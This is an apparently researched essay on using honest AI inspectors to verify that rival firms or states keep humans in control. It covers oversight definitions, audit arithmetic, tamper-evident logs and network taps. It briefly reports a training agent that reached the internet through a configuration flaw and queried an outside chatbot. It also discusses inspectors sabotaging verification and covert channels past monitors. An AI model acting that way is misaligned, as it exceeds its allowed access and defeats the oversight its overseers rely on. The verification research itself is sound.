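# Honest AI systems as inspectors of rivals' commitments to keep humans in control

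## Why a rival would check for human control, and the case for an AI inspector

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines an organisation's records, systems or procedures and reports whether the organisation is keeping an agreed commitment. It might check a promise to keep people in control of important decisions, such as a company's promise that a person will approve every large investment or a government's promise that a person will authorise every use of force. Rival companies and rival states have reasons both to want such promises from each other and to doubt them. The idea is that an AI inspector could read material that no organisation would show to a competitor, and report only whether the promise holds.

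### The pressure to delegate

Suppose managers at two competing logistics firms approve every major decision, such as which warehouses to close, which suppliers to drop and how much to borrow. Both boards would like to keep it that way, because they answer for mistakes and doubt they could take the authority back after rebuilding the company around software. But AI systems could make the same decisions in minutes, at any hour, and a firm that waits two days for a signature may lose contracts to a faster one. Each board fears that the other will stop requiring human approval, which gives it a reason to do so first.

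Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this pressure throughout the economy. They argue that as AI systems get better at decisions about investment and supply chains, firms with strict human oversight will fall behind firms that cede control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Investors will move their money to the firms that cede control. Firms will also have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate, so a board that insists on human oversight may find fewer and fewer managers able to judge the decisions they sign. Firms' ordinary incentives are enough to cause all this, even if no AI system seeks power. The paper describes a similar pressure on states, where a country that relies on people for defence or regulation may lose ground to one that gives AI systems more authority.

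This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has measured the effect at the scale it describes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But the two firms would still have a problem even if that assumption were quite doubtful, because each board only has to believe that the other might gain by delegating.

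How much they would gain does matter. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, discusses a similar case in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. AI developers might all benefit if models kept writing out their reasoning in human language, where people can monitor it, yet each might drop the practice for fear that competitors will do so first and get ahead. The report ties the kind of coordination needed to the size of the "monitorability tax", meaning what a developer gives up by keeping the safeguard. Requiring human approval also involves a tradeoff, and if waiting for a manager sets a company back very little, an informal agreement may be enough.

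### Why an unchecked promise does not relieve it

Suppose waiting is expensive, and the two firms sign an agreement to keep people approving major decisions. Each still gains by secretly breaking it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that companies may delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Breaking this promise is also easy to hide, because a manager can keep clicking "approve" on whatever the software recommends and the firm will look the same from outside. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls the general problem an "assurance dilemma", in which neither of two adversaries knows whether the other will keep its word, even after they reach a deal that benefits both.

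Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, analyse the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each firm earns 3 a year while both keep people approving decisions, and 1 a year once both have delegated those decisions to AI, since neither then has an edge and both have lost control that they valued. A firm that delegates alone earns 5 and its rival earns 0. In any single year, a firm earns more by delegating, whether its rival keeps people approving decisions (5 rather than 3) or delegates too (1 rather than 0). So both delegate and earn 1 instead of 3.

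Repeating the game helps only if breaches come to light. Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to next year's earnings relative to this year's, and let *q* be the chance that an inspector exposes a breach in any given year, after which both firms delegate for good. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth *V*, where

*V* = 5 + δ[*q*/(1 − δ) + (1 − *q*)*V*].

Solving for *V* and comparing the two values shows that a firm does at least as well by keeping the promise when *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is 0.9, the inspector has to expose a breach with a probability of at least about 11 percent a year. If the promise is unchecked, *q* is zero, and no δ below 1 satisfies the inequality.

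On these numbers, an inspector can miss most breaches in any one year and still make the promise worth keeping. But if the inspector wrongly accuses a compliant firm one year in twenty, and the rival responds as it would to a real breach, the required detection rate rises from about 11 to about 21 percent. Harack and colleagues note that even fairly impatient parties can sustain cooperation if they interact often and respond to defection quickly. An inspector that reads the logs every week could therefore do more to sustain the agreement than one that visits once a year. The model leaves out whatever a firm could infer from losing contracts, but a rival can win contracts for many reasons other than a breach.

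States have sometimes accepted promises that nobody checks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly, according to Harack and colleagues, because the great powers thought hidden violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. But states delayed a chemical weapons convention for decades until they had solved the verification problem. A promise to keep humans in control looks more like the chemical case if delegating to AI brings anything like the advantage that Kulveit and colleagues expect. A firm that keeps its promise also benefits from being checked, since otherwise it can't show that it has done so. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that industry-wide safety rules need robust evidence of compliance, so that nobody can secretly break them for a competitive advantage.

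### Who inspects whom

Any such arrangement has three roles. The inspected party is the firm or state whose commitment is being checked. The AI inspector examines the evidence and issues a verdict, which may be just a yes or a no. The relying party is the rival that receives the verdict and acts on it. In a mutual agreement, each side is the inspected party in one inspection and the relying party in the other.

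Between two rivals, the relying party has usually done the inspecting itself. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports from a dataset of international agreements that bilateral treaties use inspectors from the parties themselves 95 percent of the time. Inspectors from an institution appear in 47.4 percent of multilateral treaties but only 4.9 percent of bilateral ones. An AI inspector would bring something like the institutional arrangement to a two-party deal, because the judge would not be on the relying party's staff. Both sides would have to accept that judge, and the inspected party would be difficult to work with. Harack and colleagues assume that states will try to demonstrate compliance while also looking for ways around the checks.

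*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls an AI system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it mostly avoids asserting falsehoods. An honest system can therefore still assert something false if its beliefs are mistaken.

The same paper contains two suggestions that come close to describing the inspector's job. Parties to an agreement could have a truthful AI system confirm afterwards that each had kept its commitments. AI systems that supplement financial auditors could report on the topics the law requires while refusing to comment on commercially sensitive matters.

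### The argument in six premises

No published proposal appears to apply AI inspectors to human control in particular. Some come near it. CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes limits on the decisions AI may make, such as the decision to use force, among the possible rules whose observance states would need to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does propose that AI systems screen code, experiment logs and documents and output only findings about compliance, but the rules it has in mind restrict research. The case for AI inspection of human control has to be assembled from work on AI verification, confidential auditing and human oversight. It rests on six premises:

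1. The parties can state the commitment as facts that an inspector can check.
2. The evidence is genuine and complete.
3. The AI inspector can tell compliance from pretence.
4. The AI inspector reports honestly.
5. The verdict reveals no more than the parties agreed.
6. The AI inspector does this better than people would, or in a way that the parties find more acceptable.

A commitment to "keeping people in control" can sound like a description of someone's state of mind. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions, because nobody can verify them, and consider only those with observable structure or outcomes. A commitment about human control would therefore need to specify observable facts, such as who saw which information, how long they had, and whether they could refuse. A recorded sign-off is the easiest fact to check, but it shows only formal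 approval, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cautions that including a human in the loop "does not itself guarantee control". Effective control requires that the person has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. An agreement that covers only formal approval would therefore be of little use, even though it would be simple to inspect.

Even a well-drafted commitment can be hard to verify, because it promises that something will never happen. Our logistics firm can produce a thousand decisions that a manager examined with care, but it promised that no major decision would go through without that examination. Harack and colleagues note that showing that something exists is often straightforward, while showing that it does not exist is hard. The second premise therefore requires the evidence to be complete as well as authentic. One decision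 made off the record is enough to break the promise, and the inspector may have no way of knowing that it happened.

An AI inspector could follow up on suspicious evidence, which a program that only counts signatures cannot do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares fixed tests with human and AI auditors. Either kind of auditor can design a new test based on the results of the last one. If a manager's approvals all arrive four seconds after the recommendation, an auditor can check whether that manager ever opened the supporting files. The paper considered it unclear, though, when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for such work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* names further difficulties for its own scheme. Outside inspectors must be able to confirm that the right review happens every time, and the reviewing AI must resist manipulation and must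 not be trying to sabotage the verification. The last requirement is a matter of honesty, the fourth premise, and an AI system could meet it while being easy to fool.

Whether the inspected party will open its files at all depends on what the inspection would disclose. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. Firms have a milder form of this fear. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the inspected party feed its evidence into a secure environment that releases only a result in a pre-agreed format. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an attempt to replace the auditor with a language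 model running inside protected hardware.

The sixth premise compares AI inspectors with the alternatives, and the case for it often starts with memory. Harack argues that people can inspect computer code down to the byte and design it to retain nothing beyond what the job requires, and that human inspectors offer no such guarantee. Only part of this applies to an AI inspector. The parties can wipe its memory, which they can't do with a person, but its judgement comes from billions of learned numerical values, and nobody can read those and prove the judgement correct as one might for a short program. People are also serious competitors for the role, including embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside a company. The parties could also combine the two. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that human inspectors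 might direct AI agents to read through a company's data and pick out possible violations for further review. If that worked best, the sixth premise would be false even though AI would be useful in inspection.

### What follows if all six hold

If all six premises hold, the relying party has good reason to believe the verdict, and the inspected party can allow the inspection without revealing its business secrets. Each logistics firm can then keep its managers in charge without fearing that the other has secretly stopped doing so. That would remove one source of pressure to delegate. The firms would still need a way to respond to an adverse verdict, and a third firm that never signed could delegate as it pleased. Kulveit and colleagues raise this second problem for states, arguing that if only some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose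 people have the least influence. They expect limits on AI's role to serve mostly as stopgaps.

The consequences of a failed premise depend on which one fails. Forged or missing evidence can lead an able and honest inspector to a false "yes". A verdict that leaks secrets may be accurate, but few firms would agree to the inspection that produces it. A promise to keep people in control will probably also be hard to verify, because it concerns how people use AI systems. Harack and colleagues prefer agreements about the making of AI systems and the chips behind them to agreements about the use of finished systems, because the former are easier to verify.

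The argument also needs all six premises to hold at once. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only a 53 percent chance that all six held. The premises are probably not independent, however. An article in War on the Rocks, a security-policy magazine, argues that the familiar problems of verification interact for AI, so that an improvement in one can make another worse. For instance, better analysis detects more violations but also lets an inspector infer more about everything else in the data. An inspector that could tell from a firm's logs that its managers' approvals are a sham could probably also work out the firm's pricing strategy from them.

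## What keeping humans in control means in terms an inspector can check

The first premise is that the parties can state their commitment as facts an inspector can check. Writers on AI often describe human control with two phrases. A person is "in the loop" if a decision cannot take effect until that person acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene. If two rival firms put either phrase into a contract, their inspector would need to know exactly what it covers and whether a person in that position controls anything.

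### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person in the loop and a person on the loop by their causal roles. It compares a person in the loop to a gate that every decision must pass through. A person on the loop is more like a switch that can redirect the process, which runs even if nobody touches the switch.

Suppose the logistics firm's software recommends closing a warehouse. The manager is a gate if the warehouse closes only after they click "approve", and a switch if it closes at five o'clock unless they object. The two screens might look almost identical, but if the manager is on holiday, the warehouse stays open in the first case and closes in the second. An inspector can find out which arrangement the firm has by running a test case in which the manager doesn't respond.

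People on the loop may intervene while they watch a system run, when they review its decisions each week, or before it starts, by setting limits. A weekly review can improve next week's decisions, but it comes too late for a warehouse that has already closed. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver might still be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Whether the driver controls this car depends on which decision is meant, so an agreement between rivals has to name the decisions it covers.

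Neither position guarantees effective control. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it is still a gate, though Baum and Laux would not call that manager an overseer. A supervisor on the loop may have a stop button but too little information to know when to press it. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop can offer better protection than a perfunctory gate, and they support this by comparing two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a perfunctory sign-off may be enough to exempt a decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring.

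### What effective oversight requires

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed an overseer must meet to be effective. The overseer needs the means to intervene (causal power) and enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it (epistemic access). The overseer must also be in charge of their own actions (self-control), which somebody exhausted or drunk is not, and must want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

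At the logistics firm, a manager has causal power if a rejected closure stays rejected, and epistemic access if the manager can see the warehouse's accounts as well as the software's recommendation. The manager's self-control depends partly on the length of the shift. An inspector cannot verify the manager's intentions directly, but can read the bonus scheme. If the firm pays managers per approval, they have a reason to approve recommendations without reviewing them.

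Article 14 has some similar requirements. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Most of these are abilities, and a firm's managers could have all of them and still never reject anything. The easiest provision to check applies to certain systems that identify people. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

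*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a firm can pass even if its overseers catch no errors. In the second, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs and correctly override them. This experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not hold in another workplace or after a software update.

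Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, running experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, a firm can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Rivals have more reason than a regulator to worry about this, because each will suspect the other's excuses. They should therefore agree on the tests and the pass mark before the first inspection.

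### How people stop checking

Workshops run by Faas and colleagues give some idea of what reviewing AI output in bulk is like. They asked four groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. Some focused on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would be a poor way to choose which warehouse closures to examine. The workshops were small and intended to help design better interfaces, so they don't measure how often people miss errors in ordinary work.

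AI agents, which carry out many steps with little direction, make the job harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. Users who face one approval request after another eventually stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Over time, people who rarely do a task themselves may also lose the skill to judge it. The paper traces this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared when they have to step in.

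Their position paper draws much of its evidence from tasks other than approving an agent's actions, but it still gives the parties a reason to inspect repeatedly. A manager who has run warehouses for ten years might pass a test in January and fail it two years later, after spending each workday approving the software's recommendations, even if the firm's procedures had not changed.

Even attentive reviewers may not improve decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, though not necessarily worse than people alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and combining the two hurt performance where the AI was better than the people. If the logistics firm's software outperforms its managers, each wrong refusal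 costs the firm money, and its executives may quietly encourage managers to stop refusing.

Wilson and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" often serves to reassure, as vague environmental claims do, and they call the practice humanwashing. They also point to a legal incentive: if having a person involved exempts a system from a rule on automated decisions, a company gains by mentioning a person without saying what that person does. They accept that the phrase can fit when people give feedback to a system that is still learning, but for deployed decision systems they would ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports it. Baum and Laux think better definitions can make the terms usable. Rival firms don't need to settle this dispute, because their agreement can leave out the terms and list the facts.

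### Seven checkable claims

The table splits the promise to keep people in control into seven claims. The second column lists what an inspector could find in logs and system settings, and the third lists what requires interviews or tests.

| Claim | Logs and settings | Interviews and tests |
|---|---|---|
| An approval gate exists | An approval dated before each action | Withhold an approval and see whether the action goes ahead |
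| Nobody can bypass the gate | Software permissions, and actions with no matching approval | Try to get a decision through by another route |
| Named people hold the authority | Account permissions and the names on approvals | Ask what happened the last time someone refused |
| They see independent information | Which files they opened, and who or what wrote them | Ask them to justify a decision from the original evidence |
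| They take enough time | Hours worked, number of approvals, and time spent on each file | Time careful readers on a sample of files |
| They sometimes refuse | Refusal rates by person and type of decision | Ask for the reasons, and check whether refusals stood |
| They catch planted errors | Only the results of earlier tests | Insert bad recommendations and count how many they stop |

The first two claims are the most like ordinary software auditing. They establish formal approval, provided that the firm makes no decisions off the record. The possibility that it does is a problem for the second premise. The later claims bear more directly on effective control, but the logs become less helpful further down the list. For example, a log can show that a manager had a file open for six minutes, but not whether the manager read it.

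Reviewers can easily end up without independent information. If the software that recommends a closure also writes the only summary of the case for it, a manager who reads every word still has no way to notice a missing fact. A reviewer's own judgment can also come to depend on the software. Baum and Laux describe a hospital clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow a warning system's predictions, even when the clinician overrides it. One test would be to have managers decide some cases before they see the recommendation and other, similar cases after. If they agree with the software 80 percent of the time in the first group and 99 percent in the second, the recommendation itself is probably swaying their decisions.

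Refusals are hard to interpret on their own. If one in every hundred of the software's recommendations is bad, managers who receive 4,000 a day should see about 40 bad ones, and a month without a refusal would be strong evidence that they aren't checking. If only one in a million is bad, a month without a refusal would be normal. A firm that knows inspectors count refusals could also tell its managers to reject a few harmless proposals every week. Inspectors can avoid much of this difficulty by planting errors, because they then know which recommendations are bad. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, and somebody must intercept any that the managers approve.

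Rivals can therefore write a commitment that an inspector can check, as the first premise requires, but only if they let the inspector question and test their staff. An inspector with only the logs can hardly ever prove that people are in control, though it can sometimes prove that they are not.

### Seventy-two seconds per approval

Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough for the negative finding. Suppose the logistics firm employs 10 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and they handle 4,000 approvals a day. Together they work 80 hours, or 288,000 seconds, which allows 72 seconds for each approval. If a file takes six minutes to read, the share of files that they can have read is at most

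(10 × 480 minutes) / (4,000 × 6 minutes) = 20 percent.

The reviewers can read at most 800 files, assuming nobody takes a break. The firm would need 50 reviewers to read all 4,000. An inspector can work this out from the staff rota, the number of approvals and the reading time, without interviewing anyone. The result is only an upper limit on how many files were read properly. The reviewers may have read 800 that way, or glanced at all 4,000 and read none.

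Planted errors can help tell an overstretched review team from a careful one. If the inspector plants 30 errors at random, reviewers who read a random 20 percent of the files and catch every error in them will find about six. Their chance of finding 15 or more is about 1 in 4,000. A team that finds 25 is almost certainly reading more than a fifth of the files, unless someone has warned it about the test or the errors are visible at a glance.

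The firm can reasonably reply that most of the 4,000 approvals are trivial. It promised that people would examine major decisions, and an order for packing tape doesn't need a six-minute review. Suppose 600 of the approvals are major. Reading those files at six minutes each takes 60 hours, which leaves 20 hours for the other 3,400, or about 21 seconds each. With this risk-based triage, 10 reviewers could keep the promise. Triage is also closer to what Faas and colleagues' participants preferred than checking everything is.

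But if the software sorts approvals into major and routine, it also determines what people examine, and a warehouse closure it labels routine will get 21 seconds of review. The inspector would need to see the sorting rule, find out who can change it, and check the routine pile. If 5 percent of that pile were major decisions, a random sample of 60 files would have about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. Finding rarer mistakes would require a larger sample. If the firm argues that its reviewers can read a one-page summary in a minute, the inspector would also need to find out who wrote the summary.

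### OpenAI's reviews and halts

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for the company's most advanced models during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI wrote it to explain its own safety measures, not as a commitment to a rival, but it is detailed enough to apply the list to it. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. That review is a gate, but individual actions within the research stage have no gate and could hardly have one, since OpenAI has had as many as 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematics problem. People are on the loop in that stage, with automated monitoring and the power to halt a job.

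The halt procedure does well on the second claim. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system called the Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher didn't build a stop function into a particular program. An inspector could pick a running job, ask for a halt and time it.

How quickly a system stops also depends on how long people take to give the instruction to stop. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got a limited connection to the internet through a configuration flaw and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. A faster halt mechanism doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding whether to use it, so an inspector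 would want separate timestamps for the alert, the start of the review, the decision and the actual stop. OpenAI now has jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human decision and its delay in those cases.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is fairly clear about who has authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An inspector could ask for every recommendation that the leadership rejected, with the reasons. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated the incident, which is some evidence that people there do say no.

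The public account leaves more doubt about independent information and planted errors. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the containment around its research systems, which is a demanding test of the containment but not of the people who review the alerts. An inspector could test those people by inserting a realistic false alarm among the alerts and seeing how they respond. OpenAI also generally requires employees who use its coding tool to run a feature called Auto-Review, which sends actions it judges risky back to the employee. The inspector would have to sample the actions Auto-Review let through to check its judgment.

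OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a further requirement that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. An inspector could easily check that such a document exists and predates the run, but would need an interview to find out whether anyone with the power to stop the run had read it critically.

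### A limit on self-improving AI

The use of AI to build better AI is a harder case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, calls for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he describes this as AI models building their successors, which build their own successors in turn, "without any human intervention and understanding". An inspector would struggle to check for that directly, but the rule Amodei proposes is much more concrete. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

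Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) connects the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with each other. A verified agreement would be meant to relieve that pressure.

With a waiting period, an inspector can compare the date when training ended with logs of what the new model worked on. But in the text that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic promises not to apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", which defines the banned research by its purpose. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that safety and security work can still use the new model. Suppose an engineer has the model speed up training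 software for a safety experiment, and a month later the company trains its next frontier model with the same software. Both sides could argue about whether that broke the promise. A rule that barred the new model from named code repositories and computing clusters would be easier to check, though it would also block some useful safety work.

The 14 days begin after training, so a developer might use an unfinished version of the model before the period starts. The rule also covers only models that advance the frontier, and someone has to decide which ones do. Lifland estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but he generously assumed that the wait applied to every incremental improvement.

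Even a developer that kept the rule perfectly might have little human control over its research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Once the wait is over, the rule doesn't require a person to approve anything. In Baum and Laux's terms, the rule is a limit that people set in advance, and they count such limits as human involvement only if people can revisit them in light of how the system behaves. The waiting period gives people time to study the new model, but the developer could comply without anyone doing so.

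To check for the intervention and understanding that Amodei mentions, the parties would need to add an approval step, such as having a named researcher approve each important change to how the company trains its next model. The inspector could then choose some of those changes at random and ask the researcher who approved each one to explain, without AI help, what it does and what would happen without it. If most of the researchers could not answer, the company would have human intervention without much human understanding.

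## Whether the records and systems shown are real and complete

The second premise is that the evidence is genuine and complete. Suppose the logistics firm gives the inspector a year of approval records and a login to its approval software. Someone may have forged or rewritten the records. The software may be a demonstration copy with an approval gate that the live version lacks. The firm may also have another way of closing warehouses that leaves no trace in either.

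An inspector can test for forgery by comparing the records with copies made earlier. It can test whether the software it was shown is the version in use by withholding an approval in the live system and seeing whether a real order still goes out. But it cannot examine a record that is missing, and even thorough evidence that one process keeps the firm's managers in control does not show that no other process exists.

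The main technical proposals define in advance the full set of things to be checked, such as every entry in a log, every message that leaves a data centre, or every large block of computing. Each proposal can ensure completeness only within its set, so its usefulness here depends heavily on whether that set includes human decisions.

### Logs that the firm cannot secretly rewrite

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. In an append-only log, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an approval recorded in March changes every later hash as well.

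Suppose the firm sends its rival the latest hash every evening. The rival then has a fingerprint of the whole log up to that day without having read any of it. If the firm changes a March entry in June, its log will no longer match the hashes the rival received in the spring. Managers can also sign their entries with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

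Two firms could run such a log with ordinary hashing and signature software, without any new research. The log would show that an entry existed by a certain evening and hasn't been changed since. It would not show that the entry was true when the firm wrote it, or that the manager signed it personally, because anyone with access to the manager's key, including an AI agent, could sign.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, rejects signed receipts from the service provider because the provider is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A firm's log of its own approvals has the same problem. The log still prevents one way of cheating, writing a tidy history after learning what the inspector will ask for.

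### Random challenges

The hashes are more useful if an inspector can demand the records behind them. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the inspected party commits to all its records by handing over their hashes. The relying party later picks some of the hashes at random, and the inspected party must produce the original records in a secure evaluation environment. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the inspected party fails the challenge outright.

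A firm under this scheme cannot know which decisions the inspector will pick, so to avoid being caught it has to falsify every bad entry convincingly when it writes the entry. The inspector can also recheck old entries with better software for as long as the firm has to keep them, and may then detect forgeries it missed earlier.

If a fraction *p* of the logged decisions bypassed a human, and the inspector examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

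1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a share *p* of logged decisions bypass a human, each check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* checks miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such decision. Rarer violations need more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent confidence. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a million decisions as for ten thousand.

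Deterring a breach can take far fewer checks. In the repeated game between the two firms, the inspector needed about an 11 percent chance each year of exposing a breach. If one logged decision in a hundred bypasses a manager, 12 random checks a year are enough, or 24 if the inspector also wrongly accuses a compliant firm one year in twenty.

Some of those false accusations would come from faults in the equipment. A failed match looks the same whether the firm tampered with a record or a disk corrupted it, so a firm that tampered could blame a malfunction. The system overview therefore proposes that the parties test for typical errors beforehand and agree on an investigation that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

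The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every bypass it draws. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one with 300 checks drops from 95 to 78 percent, though more checks can make up the difference. No number of checks can find decisions that the firm never logs. If all the bypassing decisions stay off the log, *p* is zero, and the inspector will find none even if it reads every entry.

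### Recording what crosses a data centre's boundary

The firm writes its own log, so it can leave things out. A network tap, a device that copies whatever passes through a cable, gives the inspector evidence that the firm did not choose to record. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting taps on every cable between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the relying party. The operator stores the full traffic and must produce any part of it on demand.

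A separate facility could then re-run a sample of the work to check whether the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded input. If the cluster had also done undeclared work and sent out the results, the declared work would not account for all the outgoing traffic.

Both rivals need to trust the taps, and computer chips make this difficult. The system overview cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues therefore avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust. They use a splitter, which can be as simple as two fused optical fibres, to give the operator a copy of everything the taps send out. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the equipment needs random numbers, each side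 commits to a number before either reveals one, and the equipment combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

Nobody has built the complete device. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans up traffic at roughly 100 gigabits a second, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also needs guards and sensors around the building, because a single untapped cable or hidden radio would defeat it.

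Taps could provide one valuable piece of evidence about human control. If an AI agent in the cluster closes warehouses by sending commands to other software, those commands pass through a tap. The inspector could check whether a manager's approval came in before each command went out. It would not learn what the manager did before approving, because that happens outside the cluster.

Hiding an AI's decisions is also easier for a firm than smuggling out a model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much secret information could still get past their device. In the worst case, tiny variations in the output of a cluster of 200,000 chips could carry 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, so leaking the same model that way would take more than 20 million years.

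But a decision to close a warehouse can be sent as a single bit, so a thousand bits a day would be enough for all 600 of the logistics firm's major decisions. The device also does not restrict what the operator can secretly send in, so a hidden system could receive the firm's accounts disguised as ordinary requests. Cankaya and colleagues recognise that hidden computation combined with very small signals is still a risk, and say that defending against it requires separate checks on how the chips inside are used.

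### Accounting for large-scale computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out what those checks would involve. States would verify that each declared use of computing is what its operator says it is and follows the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

For a known data centre, one method works like a financial audit. Inspectors re-run samples of the declared jobs to confirm that they are real and use as much computing as the operator claims. They also estimate the data centre's total computing from physical measurements such as power use. If the measurements suggest 100 units of computing and the declared jobs add up to 80, the operator has to explain the other 20.

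These sensors are one of the paper's six layers of evidence, which are meant to be largely independent so that each can catch what another misses. Two others are security features built into the chips and taps on the connections between chips. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies. These three are also among the ways to look for undeclared data centres.

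Chip makers already include some of the security features, and states would need fairly little preparation to start the programmes that rely on people. According to the 2025 paper, states could probably get around the technical layers until research had made substantial progress. Even narrower schemes need to account for undeclared computation. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, discusses proposals to show that monitored chips only run permitted models and never train new ones. These proposals include such accounting alongside checks on declared work.

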